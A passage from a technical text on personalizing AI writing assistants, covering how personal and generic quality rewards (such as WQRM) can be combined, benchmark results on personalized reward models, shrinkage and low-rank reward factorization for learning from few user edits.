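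Too little data may partly explain the weak results on style, even though the 487 paragraphs, at about 290 words each, total some 140,000 words, far more than many people could supply in any one genre. For the largest model, the loss on the held-out paragraphs rose from 1.33 after the first pass through the training data to 1.43 after the third, which is usually a sign of overfitting. The papers also spanned 13 years and were shaped by co-authors, reviewers and journal styles, so they may not have contained a single personal style for the adapter to learn. Sawant may still be right that changing the weights would succeed where prompts fail, but the results from this adapter do not support that.

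## Combining a personal reward with a generic quality reward

A model that learned a user's habits perfectly would also learn the bad ones, such as leaving out the space after commas. To guard against this, a developer can score each draft with both a personal reward, based on this user's preferences, and a generic quality reward, based on the preferences of people in general. The assistant then needs a rule for choosing a draft when the two rewards rank the drafts differently.

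### Building a quality reward from expert edits

The generic reward can also come from edits, as long as experts make them. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) turned paragraphs from well-regarded publications into writing instructions, and had language models write new paragraphs of literary fiction and creative non-fiction from them. They hired 18 professional writers to correct the new paragraphs using a list of seven kinds of fault, such as clichés and unnecessary exposition. The resulting corpus, LAMP, contains 8,035 edits to 1,057 paragraphs.

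When annotators compare two machine-written texts, both may have the same faults, so a model learns little about good writing from the choice between them. An edited paragraph should have fewer faults than its draft, so the researchers count it as better without asking anyone to compare the two. When writers did compare versions, they tended to rank paragraphs edited by a writer first, those edited by a language model second and unedited ones last.

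Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used LAMP, which they count as 1,282 pairs, to train a reward model called WQRM. The corpus includes a quality score from 1 to 10 for each paragraph before and after editing. If a draft scored 4 and its edited version 7, the pair gives four training examples:

- The draft followed by the edit, with the answer "second."
- The edit followed by the draft, with the answer "first."
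- The draft alone, with the answer 4.
- The edit alone, with the answer 7.

Using both orders prevents the model from learning that the better text always comes second. The 1,000 training pairs produced 4,000 examples this way. The most accurate version of WQRM started from ModernBERT-Large, a model that reads text but does not generate it. It condenses each paragraph into an embedding, and a final layer converts the embedding into a score between 1 and 10.

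### How well the reward predicts people's judgments

To test WQRM, the researchers assembled 4,729 judgments of which of two texts is better written, so guessing would be right half the time. The judgments came from five datasets. Experts made them in four datasets, and members of the public made them in the fifth, LM Arena. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each judge agreed with the human judgment.

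| Judge | Synthetic Mirror | Art or Artifice | LAMP | Style Mimic | LM Arena | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WQRM | 99.8 | 80.6 | 72.6 | 67.3 | 51.0 | 74.3 |
| Pangram, a detector of machine text | 100.0 | 72.6 | 56.5 | 47.3 | 48.4 | 65.0 |
| o3 | 67.7 | 85.4 | 41.4 | 67.5 | 59.6 | 64.3 |
| Skywork, a general reward model | 90.3 | 68.1 | 54.2 | 34.0 | 55.8 | 60.5 |
| GPT-4o with five examples | 39.5 | 68.8 | 40.3 | 67.3 | 55.5 | 54.3 |
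| o1 | 25.8 | 67.4 | 39.8 | 68.7 | 56.7 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4o | 7.5 | 56.2 | 37.8 | 47.7 | 55.4 | 40.9 |

Several existing models averaged near or below 50%, partly because they preferred machine-written text. Synthetic Mirror pairs a human-written text with a machine-written one, and GPT-4o agreed with the experts on only 7.5% of these pairs. In an example from the paper, a language model rated a machine-written version of a restaurant scene above the original by Annie Ernaux, a Nobel laureate in literature.

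WQRM is probably not as good as its average score suggests. It got nearly every pair in Synthetic Mirror right, but so did Pangram, which only detects machine text. The LAMP pairs came from the same corpus as WQRM's training data. On the other three datasets, o3 did better, though only negligibly on Style Mimic. WQRM has therefore learned to recognize machine prose and the preferences of the writers who edited LAMP, but the benchmark is weaker evidence that it has learned a broader standard of quality.

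The LM Arena result matters most for a personal assistant. WQRM predicted the public's choices there with 51% accuracy, no better than chance. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that these votes are broader and possibly noisier than expert judgments. The public may also want something different from what professional writers want. There would then be more than one generic standard, and a developer would have to choose between them before considering the individual user.

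The researchers ran a second test to see whether professionals liked the texts that WQRM selected. They generated 100 first drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. Models trained on the LAMP edits then produced 20 revisions of each draft, and the researchers discarded any revision that WQRM scored below its first draft. Nine professional writers ranked the first draft, a random remaining revision and the highest-scoring revision, with three writers ranking each set. The first drafts had an average rank of 2.26, the random revisions 2.09 and the highest-scoring revisions 1.58, so most of the improvement came from picking the highest-scoring revision instead of a random one.

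The experts preferred the text with the higher WQRM score in 66% of comparisons, and in 72.2% when the scores differed by more than one point. An individual expert agreed with WQRM only 55% of the time when the gap was at most half a point, but 80% of the time when it was over three points. A small difference in the generic score is therefore weak evidence that one text is better, which matters when the score conflicts with a user's taste.

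WQRM works less well on text further from literary prose. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) compared its scores with people's labels for low-quality text. The correlation was 0.25 for news articles and 0.15 for passages from MS MARCO, a dataset for search engine research. For news, it rose to 0.48 when the scores were compared with the number of individual problems people had marked. Scores for work emails, which LAMP was not built to cover, deserve at least as much caution.

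### Quality rewards since 2025

Later quality rewards draw their standards from other sources. *UniCreative* (2026) trained a judge to write a critique of two texts before picking one, on the grounds that a score such as 8 out of 10 is ambiguous without a fixed reference. The judge agreed with 80.7% of the labels in a creative-writing test, compared with 73.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 78% for the best models that choose without a critique. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, point out that a judge can pick the better text for the wrong reasons. They trained theirs on 60,000 pairs, 12,000 of them with critiques written by people, and rewarded it for covering the points a well-founded critique should make. It outperformed judges trained with the other methods across seven benchmarks, including the LM Arena pairs from Chakrabarty's test.

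*From Coarse to Fine* (2026) trains a reward without critiques or expert edits. It removes some of the requirements from a writing request, has a model answer the reduced request, and treats that answer as worse than the answer to the full request. The resulting reward measures whether a text meets the request and has little to do with style. Li and colleagues, in *Aligning Autoresearch*, used experts' finished texts. A model writes criteria that separate the expert texts from the current model's as widely as possible, and the researchers repeat this until they find no clear gap. They then train the writing model against the criteria. They acknowledge that the criteria may be biased toward their own model and do not yet fully capture expert quality.

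### A weighted sum, a floor or a deviation

The combination rules are easiest to compare on one example. Here are three drafts of the message about the Thursday report:

- **Draft A** apologizes, explains the delay at length and gives the new date.
- **Draft B** is "The report will arrive on Thursday because finance sent the figures late."
- **Draft C** is "Late. Thursday now."

The table gives each a made-up generic score and a made-up personal score, for a user who likes short messages. The last three columns combine them by a *weighted sum*:

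(1 − w) × generic score + w × personal score

| Draft | Generic score | Personal score | w = 0.1 | w = 0.4 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 7.4 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 6.9 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 7.2 |

A's total is 8 − 6w, B's is 7 − w and C's is 4 + 4w. A and B tie at w = 0.2, and B and C tie at w = 0.6. A therefore has the highest total below 0.2, B between 0.2 and 0.6, and C above 0.6.

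It is hard to choose w because its effect depends on how widely each score varies. If the personal reward gave the same drafts scores of 1, 3 and 4, the order of the user's preferences would not change, but B would win when w is between 0.33 and 0.75. A developer who had set w to 0.25 would get draft A instead of B.

A *quality floor* rejects every draft whose generic score is below a minimum, then picks the remaining draft with the highest personal score. A floor of 6 rejects C and picks B, which has a personal score of 6 against A's 2. Any floor above 4 and up to 7 gives the same result. A floor can also select compromises that a weighted sum never would. If B had scored 6 for quality and 4.5 for personal fit, a floor of 6 would still have selected it, but it would have lost under a weighted sum at every value of w. Even at w = 0.4, where the higher of A's and C's weighted scores is at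 its lowest, both get 5.6 and B would have had only 5.4.

The WQRM results give some support for using a floor. If these generic scores behaved like WQRM's, A's one-point lead over B would be weak evidence that experts prefer A, so the personal score could reasonably decide between them. B's three-point lead over C would be much stronger evidence that experts prefer B, so there would be more reason to hesitate before giving the user draft C.

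But a floor of 6 rejects a draft that scores 5.9 and accepts one that scores 6.0, even though experts could hardly tell them apart. A floor also requires scores with a fixed meaning, which a Bradley–Terry reward does not provide. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards in the same context, so adding 100 to every score for one request would leave its predictions unchanged. A weighted sum would still rank the drafts in the same order, but a floor of 6 would accept them all. A developer can avoid this problem by comparing drafts for the same request, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did when they discarded revisions that scored below the first draft.

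The third rule adds a *personal deviation* to the shared score:

personal reward = generic score + deviation

The deviation is how much more or less this user likes a text than people in general do. It is zero for a user with average taste, so the assistant can start a new user at zero and adjust the deviation as edits arrive. Adjusting it too quickly risks overfitting to the first few edits.

### Counting average taste twice

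Adding a generic score to a personal reward counts the preferences they share twice. The generic score contains average taste because it comes from people's judgments. A personal reward learned from a user's edits usually contains much of the same taste, since most users also dislike clichés and prefer sentences that make sense. The deviation rule avoids this double counting, which is an easy mistake to make with the other two rules.

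Adding a user's own values to the generic values can reverse a decision. If readers in general value an apology at 2 points but this user dislikes apologies and values one at −1, the sum is 1, so the assistant includes an apology that the user will delete. The user's deviation from average taste is −3, and adding that to the generic value gives −1, which correctly matches the user's own value.

Something similar happens with the three drafts if the personal scores represent the user's overall opinion. Their deviations from the generic scores are then −6 for A, −1 for B and 4 for C. Adding these deviations to the generic scores gives back the personal scores of 2, 6 and 8, so C ranks first. Adding the personal scores themselves to the generic scores gives 10, 13 and 12, so B ranks first. B may well be the better email, but a developer who meant to leave the decision to the user would have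 accidentally overruled that user.

The arithmetic also clarifies what w does in a weighted sum. If the personal score equals the generic score plus a deviation d, the weighted sum simplifies to

generic score + w × d

A developer may therefore set w low either because they don't trust an estimate of d based on only a few edits, or because they think experts should influence the user's prose. Only the first reason weakens as the user makes more edits, so using a single number for both gives no basis for deciding when to raise it.

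To learn the deviation from edits, a model can start with the generic score and explain only what is left over. The Bradley–Terry formula would give the probability that this user prefers the edit to the draft as

1 / (1 + exp(−[generic gain + deviation gain]))

where each gain is the edit's score minus the draft's, with the generic scores rescaled to suit the formula. If a user adds contractions to a stiff draft and the generic gain is 2, the formula already predicts this choice with a probability of 88%, so the edit barely changes the estimate of the deviation. If the user replaces "cozy" with "comfortable" and the generic gain is 0, the prediction is 50%, and the edit has about four times as much influence. This does gradually what Jeong's division into global and personal edits does with a label.

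### Evidence that personal fit and general quality differ

The choice of rule matters little if the two rewards nearly always agree. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested how much they disagree. They took questions people had asked about arts, lifestyle and society, each with a list of points the asker wanted the answer to cover. The language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, one that covered these points and one that deliberately avoided them. The preferences therefore concern content more than prose style.

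Five annotators and a final checker reviewed all 2,830 pairs on a scale from 1 to 5. Across the three subject areas, the preferred answers averaged 4.84 to 4.93 for personal fit, and the rejected ones averaged 1.44 to 1.49. The annotators also found the rejected answers somewhat worse in general, although Ma and colleagues conclude that the pairs differ only in personal fit. The rejected answers averaged 4.55 to 4.72 for factual accuracy, against 4.94 to 4.99 for the preferred answers, and 4.30 to 4.55 for helpfulness, against 4.89 to 4.97.

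A reward model was right about a pair if it scored the preferred answer higher. In the main test, the models received the question and the answers but no information about the user. The best of them, again Gemini 3 Flash, was right about 72.4% of pairs on arts, 75.9% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society. When it also received the list of points the user wanted, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. About a quarter of the pairs thus depended on information about the user.

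A model given no information about the user still picks the preferred answer three times out of four. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between personal wishes and common sense. In one case, the user wanted advice on communicating with a supervisor. The preferred answer suggested a structured conversation, while the rejected one dealt only with technical matters. Most people would probably prefer the first. Adding a personal reward to a generic quality reward without correcting for this overlap counts the shared taste twice.

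The small differences in general quality probably helped too. Differences in wording might have helped as well, since a simple classifier using only the frequencies of words like "the" and "of" identified the preferred answer 61% to 65% of the time. But rewriting every answer in different words changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most about two percentage points, so their accuracy did not depend mainly on particular phrases.

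Adding a user's past questions to the input made general reward models less accurate. Their accuracy recovered, and often exceeded its original level, when a separate model first turned those questions into a list of what the user would probably want. Accuracy on the benchmark also did not reliably predict how useful a reward model would be. Of six models tested further, the smallest InternLM2 model was the least accurate in every subject area but the second best when used to select answers that met users' wishes and to train a model to produce them.

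*PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines both standards in one judgment. Nine evaluators chose the answer that best matched a described person and was also the most helpful, because the researchers did not want to reward personalization at the expense of content. All seven reward models tested scored lower on questions written for a particular person than on general ones. The best model's score fell from 82.3% to 76.1%, and ArmoRM's fell from 72.9% to 57.9%. Ordinary chat models also scored lower on the personal questions, so the drops are not evidence of a weakness specific to reward models. Because the evaluators made a single choice using both standards, their labels cannot be used to determine how much weight to give fit relative to helpfulness.

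### Choosing among 64 drafts

A reward can improve an assistant without retraining if the assistant writes several drafts and keeps the one that scores highest. *PrefReward* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this with a purely personal reward, equivalent to w = 1. A language model assigns each text a distribution over 41 style labels, such as "formal" and "concise," and a draft scores higher the closer its distribution is to the average of the user's past texts. A draft can therefore score lower for being more concise than the user normally is. When the reward selected from ten drafts, word overlap with the user's real reviews was 0.339 with one model and 0.316 with another, slightly higher than the best competing method's 0.328 and 0.314. *PrefReward* did not evaluate the quality of the reviews.

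In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) measured how much an assistant could gain by always choosing the best of several candidate responses. For each request, Qwen2.5-7B was given some of the user's history and generated up to 64 candidates. The nine datasets covered headlines, paper titles, tweets, answers to questions and explanations of product recommendations. The researchers scored each candidate's overlap with a reference text using ROUGE-L, which counts the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. The baseline was a single random candidate, and the upper limit was the candidate chosen by an ideal selector with access to the reference.

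General reward models achieved very little of this possible improvement. The table shows the share that the best of four such models achieved with 64 candidates.

| Task | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| News headlines | 4% |
| Paper titles | 2% |
| Tweets | 8% |
| Answers on arts, lifestyle and society | −5%, −5%, 0% |
| Recommendations on Amazon, Yelp and Google | 23%, 6%, 11% |

A negative share means that the selected candidate overlapped less with the reference than a random one did. Adding candidates also reduced overlap for some short texts. With InternLM2's reward model, overlap fell by 0.038 for paper titles and 0.025 for tweets as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 64. Each extra candidate was another chance of selecting a text with general appeal that did not resemble the user's.

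The researchers then trained a small ranker with 2.8 million parameters, compared with roughly 7 or 8 billion for the reward models. The ranker uses Qwen's embeddings of the request, the user's history and a candidate to predict how closely that candidate will match the reference. Because it works from embeddings instead of text, it takes very little compute to run. It beat all four general reward models on all nine datasets, by 0.010 to 0.048. One of those reward models outperformed the ranker after the researchers retrained it on the same candidates, so the problem was what it had originally been trained to reward.

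These results show that general reward models are poor at finding the candidate closest to a reference text, but the results are weaker evidence about individual taste. When Ma and colleagues gave each user another person's fitted preferences or history, the overlap changed by at most 0.0008 for every trained method, including their own. The ranker may have learned mostly what a typical human headline or review looks like. Ma and colleagues think the candidates were already personal because the model had seen the user's history when it wrote them. They also describe the references as the users' own writing, but those for the three question-answering datasets came from *Personalized RewardBench*, where Gemini wrote the answers.

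Overlap with a user's text also doesn't measure quality, and like edit distance, it ignores meaning. If the reference is "The report is late," the false "The report is not late" gets a ROUGE-L score of 0.89, while the accurate "It will be late" gets only 0.25. Some of the possible gain is presumably luck, since one of 64 candidates is likely to share a few extra words with the reference by chance. The candidate with the highest ROUGE-L score also had the highest score on BLEU, another measure of overlap, in only 12% to 37% of cases. No selector could have predicted these chance matches, so the reward models' low shares of the possible gain exaggerate how badly they did. The researchers leave a study with human readers to future work.

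### Whose standard should count

When the two rewards conflict, there is a good argument for following the user. An email goes out under the user's name, often to someone the user knows and the assistant does not. An old colleague, for example, might find "Late. Thursday now." perfectly friendly. A generic reward's scores are also less authoritative than they appear, because they depend on whose judgment was chosen to train it. When Chakrabarty and colleagues retrained WQRM for a later comparison, they added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors and scored every paragraph 10. That standard is defensible for literary fiction but doesn't suit a note about a delivery date.

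Experts do not always agree with each other either. Motwani and colleagues had a model judge stories repeatedly to average out random variation, but accept that reasonable judges may still differ and that the true order of quality is not always well defined. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) found far more variance between annotators (2.00) than between source passages (0.31) when it analyzed 26 people's judgments of whether wording suited its context. A person one standard deviation more lenient than average had about four times the odds of approving the same wording. Lenient and strict annotators might still rank the texts in the same order, so this does not prove that their tastes differed, but whether a draft clears a quality floor can depend on who scored it.

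A shared standard could also make everyone's writing more alike. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite research showing that people who write with language models produce less varied content. If every assistant optimized its drafts for the same quality reward, a user with unusual taste would have to undo the same changes each time.

The argument for experts and readers is that users miss faults. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) cites studies in which people found AI-assisted scientific prose more readable, which can make writers more confident and lead them to edit less. It also cites studies that found that such prose lacked detail and insight. Writers can misjudge their readers, too. A user who sends "Late. Thursday now." to a new client may never learn that the client found it rude.

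Whether the user knows about the fault seems to matter most. A user who leaves out an apology may have decided against it or may never have thought of it. An assistant could find out by asking once, for example by offering the short version and mentioning that a new client would probably expect an explanation. If the user sends the short version anyway, the assistant should treat this as taste and stop raising the matter for similar messages. Such questions take up the user's time, so they make sense only when the generic scores are far apart, where experts would probably agree. In private correspondence, the user should then make the final decision. For a company's public statements or safety instructions, the organization or the reader bears more of the consequences, which is a good reason to keep a minimum quality standard that one employee's taste cannot lower.

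### Accuracy is not a matter of taste

A user's control over style should not extend to making the assistant state falsehoods, but a weighted sum allows this if accuracy is only one of the qualities in the generic score. If draft C named the wrong day and lost three points from its generic score, it would still score highest overall whenever w was above 0.75. Existing reward models already combine qualities this way. For example, ArmoRM merges 19 scores, including correctness and verbosity, into one, so a high score on one quality can make up for a low score on another.

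It is safer to check accuracy first and compare only the drafts that pass. *EnGRICH* uses this structure to train a judge, which gets no reward for a wrong verdict, however good its critique, and between 1 and 1 + λ for a correct one, depending on the critique. Here λ sets how much the critique counts. The researchers withheld credit for critiques that led to wrong verdicts because they expected a model to exploit that credit. A writing assistant could likewise reject any draft that contradicts its source or adds an unsupported claim, then apply the personal and generic rewards to the rest.

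A generic quality reward such as WQRM cannot do this check, because it scores a paragraph without the notes or messages that would show whether its claims are true. Its training data also includes invented facts as improvements. In one LAMP example, the instruction asked for an account of dinners with a father at a Japanese restaurant, and the writer who edited the draft added that the narrator's mother had died two years earlier. The addition gives the scene a purpose, which is good editing in fiction, but an assistant that invented such a detail in a real letter would be lying on its user's behalf.

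The check should apply to what the assistant writes, not to the user's corrections, which may contain facts the assistant does not have.

Some choices affect both style and accuracy. A user who likes confident prose might regularly change "should arrive on Thursday" to "will arrive on Thursday." An assistant that learned this as a preference for directness would start promising dates that the finance department had not promised. It can still make messages more direct by cutting phrases such as "I just wanted to say that," which don't tell the reader how certain the date is.

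## Learning from few edits without overfitting

If a user changes "should arrive on Thursday" to "will arrive on Thursday" once, they may prefer confident prose, or they may have just learned that the date is confirmed. In the second case, an assistant that adopts a confident tone has learned a false preference. A few more edits would probably make the reason clear, but the assistant has to write its next draft before it gets them.

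### Four errors and the tests that expose them

The simplest form of overfitting is treating an accident of one edit as a rule. A developer can check for this by hiding some of a user's edits, learning from the rest, and testing how well the result predicts the hidden ones. This test doesn't show whether a rule is specific to the user, because a rule such as "add contractions" would predict almost anybody's edits. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) adds a comparison with other people by scoring each user's hidden choices with preferences learned from that user, from the whole population, and from one random other user. If the other user's preferences predict the choices just as well, the system has learned nothing specific to this person.

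An assistant can also mistake a topic for a style. If a user's first five edits are all to emails about late deliveries, the edited versions will contain many apologies, and the assistant may conclude that the user apologizes a lot. Testing on new topics would expose the mistake. Gao and colleagues found a similar problem in retrieval. When a Wikipedia page had a subject close to news or film, CIPHER sometimes retrieved what it had learned from news articles or movie reviews, for which the user wanted quite different summaries. High test scores don't rule out this problem. *PersRM-R1* (2025), a reward model that learns from a few samples of a person's writing, reached 93.8% and 94.6% accuracy on two test sets, against 67.8% and 69.2% for a general reward model of the same size. Such scores are good evidence about style only if the competing texts cover the same subjects.

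An assistant can learn a real preference but apply it in the wrong place, for instance by sending a new client the four-word message that suits an old colleague. Only a test on new recipients would catch this. A user can also drop a preference, perhaps after changing jobs. To detect that, a developer has to have the assistant learn from earlier edits and test it on later ones. Testing on randomly chosen edits would miss errors about topic, recipient and date, because those edits would come from the same topics, recipients and months as the ones the assistant learned from.

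### One description for every kind of text

Gao and colleagues measured how much worse a learner does when it ignores context. They compared CIPHER with two learners that kept a single description of the user for every kind of document. One wrote five drafts without learning, had GPT-4 describe the user's preferences from the edits to those drafts, and used that description for the remaining 195 rounds. The other rewrote its description in every round, using all the edits so far. The table gives the total edit distance in tokens.

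| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description, from the first five edits | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One description, rewritten every round | 57,915 | 26,852 |

On summaries, one learner increased the user's work by 35%, to 65,218, and the other by 20%, to 57,915. The first figure varied a great deal between the three runs (standard deviation 17,466), probably because it depended on which documents came up in the first five rounds. The second was much steadier (2,210) and still clearly worse than no learning. That learner wasn't short of data, since it had 199 edits by the end, but no single description could fit a user who wanted playful stories from news articles and brief bullet points from Wikipedia.

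Gao and colleagues suggest that a description makes the drafts more specialized, so a wrong description leads to more editing. An ordinary summary is a plain paragraph, which is moderately far from all five styles the user wanted, while a summary written as a children's story is close to one of them and further from most of the others. The token counts fit this explanation. The learner that used only the first five edits produced about 415 tokens per summary, compared with 220 without learning. Nearly all of its output must have been drafts, because it wrote only one description. A user who wanted brief bullet points therefore had about twice as much text to cut.

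On emails, the same two learners reduced editing by 21% and 14%. The drafts stayed about the same length, and the four email styles overlap, so a phrase such as "clear and direct" would do little harm in any of them. The descriptions matched the right source at close to chance rates on both tasks, with 22% to 23% on summaries (chance was 20%) and 24% to 26% on emails (chance was 25%). Gao and colleagues point out that the rate was lower on summaries, but that difference can't explain why one description hurt summaries and helped emails.

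To do better, an assistant has to find the past edits that apply to the new text. On summaries, CIPHER was right more often when it retrieved one past context (72% or 82% of the time, depending on the embedding model) than when it retrieved five (66% or 76%). On emails, it did no better than chance. Even a description that ignored context reduced editing on emails by 21%, which makes CIPHER's large reduction there a little less puzzling.

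Separating contexts leaves fewer edits to learn from in each one. Two hundred rounds over five sources still provide 40 edits per source, but a person who has made ten edits across five kinds of correspondence has made an average of only two per kind.

### Borrowing from other users

With so few edits, an assistant can use what it knows about other people as a starting point. Suppose that users of a service average 20 words a sentence. Their personal averages differ from one another with a standard deviation of 3 words, and the average in one user's edited texts varies from text to text with a standard deviation of 6. These figures are invented, but it is realistic for one person's texts to vary more than people do. Statisticians call the following method *shrinkage*, because it pulls each person's estimate toward the group:

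estimate = w × (the user's own mean) + (1 − w) × (the mean of all users)

If n is the number of edits, the best weight is

w = n / (n + 6²/3²) = n / (n + 4)

Two edits that average 12 words get a weight of 2/6, so the assistant moves its estimate a third of the way from 20 words toward 12, to 17.3. Sixteen edits that average 14 words get a weight of 16/20, which gives an estimate of 15.2. The user with sixteen edits gets the shorter estimate, despite having a longer average, because far more evidence supports it.

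The shrunken estimate lowers the average squared error over many users. With two edits, using only the user's own mean gives an error of 6²/2 = 18, while ignoring the user and assuming 20 words for everybody gives 3² = 9. An assistant that relied only on two edits would therefore overfit and do worse than one that never personalized. The shrunken estimate does better than both, with an error of 6. With sixteen edits, the user's own mean has an error of 2.25 and the shrunken estimate 1.8, so by then the choice between them hardly matters.

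If an assistant adds a personal deviation for each user to a generic score, the same weight can control how quickly that deviation moves away from zero. The weight has to be set separately for each feature. If nearly all users agree about a feature, it takes many edits to justify an exception. If users differ widely and each is consistent, as with British and American spelling, one or two edits are enough.

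Shrinkage works worst for unusual writers. If a user's true average is 11 words, three standard deviations below the mean, the assistant's estimate after two edits averages 17 words. Its expected squared error is 38, compared with 18 from using the edits alone. With two edits, shrinkage lowers the expected error for everyone whose true average is within 6 words of the mean, which would be about 95% of users if averages follow a bell curve. It harms the rest, who arguably have the most to gain from a personal assistant. After sixteen edits, the estimate for the 11-word writer averages 12.8, so these users do get drafts that suit them, but only after more editing.

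*P-GenRM* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. This reward model sorts users into groups of similar people, and the groups in its test data were very unequal in size. Its accuracy was 65.32% over all samples and 65.21% when averaged over groups, with each group counted equally. The model was evidently not much less accurate for members of small groups overall. However, the method's own clustering defined the groups, and it has to put even a person who resembles nobody into one of them. The group's average would not show how poorly the model did for that person.

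### Personal rewards built from shared components

Sentence length is a single number, while a personal reward has to score whole texts. One way to learn such a reward from little data is to assume that people's tastes are different mixtures of the same few ingredients:

r(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_K φ_K(x, y)

Each φ is a *component*, a reward function that all users share, and the weights w belong to one user. Shivaswamy and Joachims' linear reward has the same form, but here the features are learned instead of chosen by the developer. Training fits the components and everyone's weights together, using the choices of many users. The components then stay fixed, so only a handful of weights must be learned for a new user. Researchers call this a *low-rank* reward because the table of every user's score for every text can be computed from two much smaller tables, one with K weights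 per user and one with K component scores per text.

Suppose there are two components, brevity and warmth, and each user's weights on them add up to 1. A long, apologetic email about the Thursday report scores 2 for brevity and 8 for warmth, while "Late. Thursday now." scores 9 for brevity and 2 for warmth. A user with weight w on brevity gives the long email 8 − 6w and the short one 2 + 7w, and so prefers the short one if w is above 0.46. A single choice between the two emails therefore makes about half of the possible weights unlikely. A separate model trained from scratch on this user's choices would learn almost nothing from one of them.

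Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, built a system of this kind called PReF. They first tested it on simulated users, each with two traits such as a liking for concise answers. PReF's answers beat the unpersonalized model's 77% of the time after five choices from a new user, 83% after ten and 85% after twenty. A separate reward model for each user needed about 25 times as much data to perform as well. PReF also penalizes large weights, a form of shrinkage, and without the penalty its results varied more between training runs. But the penalty pulls the weights toward zero, which represents a user with no preferences. Pulling them toward the average user's weights would be closer to the sentence-length example.

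Shenfeld and colleagues then recruited 28 volunteers, who each chose between two answers 30 times. PReF learned from the first 15 choices. In the other 15, the volunteers preferred its personalized answer to GPT-4o's ordinary one 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. This is encouraging because the components came entirely from simulated users. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from personalization. If most volunteers liked the same changes, a single new default would have pleased them. Giving each volunteer answers tailored to someone else would have tested this.

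Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) used a similar method in *LoRe*, with weights that can't be negative and must add up to 1. They reported large gains for new users, but Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) found much smaller gains when they reran LoRe alongside their own method, VRF, in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. The table shows how often each method predicted which of two texts a new user would prefer. PRISM is a collection of conversations in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers from 21 language models.

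| Method and test | Choices per new user | Accuracy | Same model for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe, simulated users | 9 | 93.3% | 86.4% |
| LoRe, people comparing summaries | 50 | 66.2% to 66.7% | 60.0% to 64.3% |
| LoRe, PRISM | about 4 | 71.0% | 61.0% |
| LoRe, PRISM, as run by Lee and colleagues | varies | 59.7% | 60.2% |
| VRF, PRISM | varies | 61.6% | 60.2% |

The 93.3% is partly a product of the test, which made the low-rank assumption true by defining each simulated user's taste as a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models. On PRISM, the ten-point gain that Bose and colleagues reported disappeared in Lee and colleagues' later run, and even VRF gained only 1.4 points. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because Lee and colleagues used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, while Bose and colleagues built on an existing reward model. Still, a gain that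 depends so heavily on the set-up is weak evidence that four choices will capture a real person's taste.

PReF also clearly overfit in the later run. Among the simulated users with the most varied tastes, it was right 94.4% of the time for those in its training data but only 81.1% of the time for new ones. A model that treated everyone alike did better on the new users, at 90.5%.

VRF tries to avoid this by keeping track of how certain it is. It turns each of a user's choices into an estimate with its own variance σᵢ², then combines the estimates μᵢ with more weight on the certain ones:

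μ = Σ (μᵢ / σᵢ²) / Σ (1 / σᵢ²)

The same formula would also work for edits of uneven quality. Suppose a careful edit gives an estimate of 12 words per sentence with a variance of 4, and a hasty one gives 18 with a variance of 36. The combined estimate is 12.6 words, whereas a plain average would be 15. An assistant would need some way to tell that the second edit was hasty, perhaps from the time the user spent on it.

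### Personas from a few choices

A persona, a written description of a person's tastes, can also supply what a few choices leave out. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) builds one from a user's choices, typically 5 to 15. A language model predicts each choice without knowing anything about the user and explains its prediction. SynthesizeMe discards the explanations that led to wrong predictions. It repeats this with ten random subsets of the choices and keeps the explanations that best help the model predict some choices it has set aside. The model then writes a persona from these explanations. SynthesizeMe runs ten more trials to select the past choices that are most useful as examples, and adds the persona and examples to the prompt of a model that judges new answers for this user.

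SynthesizeMe's check on hidden choices serves the same purpose as PROSE's check against earlier texts, but it is weak when so few choices are hidden. If three were hidden, worthless explanations would lead to three correct predictions by luck one time in eight. If the ten attempts were independent and all worthless, there would be a 74% chance that at least one of them predicted all three choices correctly.

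Ryan and colleagues tested SynthesizeMe on 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a public voting site (now LM Arena), and 723 people from PRISM. They kept only pairs of answers on which five automatic judges disagreed, which makes the test hard. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, SynthesizeMe's prompts raised accuracy from 56.7% to 62.0% on Chatbot Arena and from 54.4% to 57.8% on PRISM. On Chatbot Arena, five choices were enough to beat the unpersonalized judge, and each further choice added about 0.8 percentage points.

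These gains came from the examples. With the same judge, a persona alone scored 53.7% and 53.8%, slightly below the scores without personalization, although personas did help a smaller model. Ryan and colleagues also trained a reward model on other people's choices, with no personal information, and it reached 71.5% and 63.5%. Adding personas to it changed these figures by less than the margin of error. A developer with thousands of other users' choices should therefore probably use them to train a good general model first.

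The personas were also not very specific to their users. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a language model, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether the personas matched these statements. Personas from the 70B model matched their own user's statement 56.1% of the time and a random user's 46% to 47% of the time. Much of a typical persona, such as a liking for accuracy and clear structure, would fit many people.

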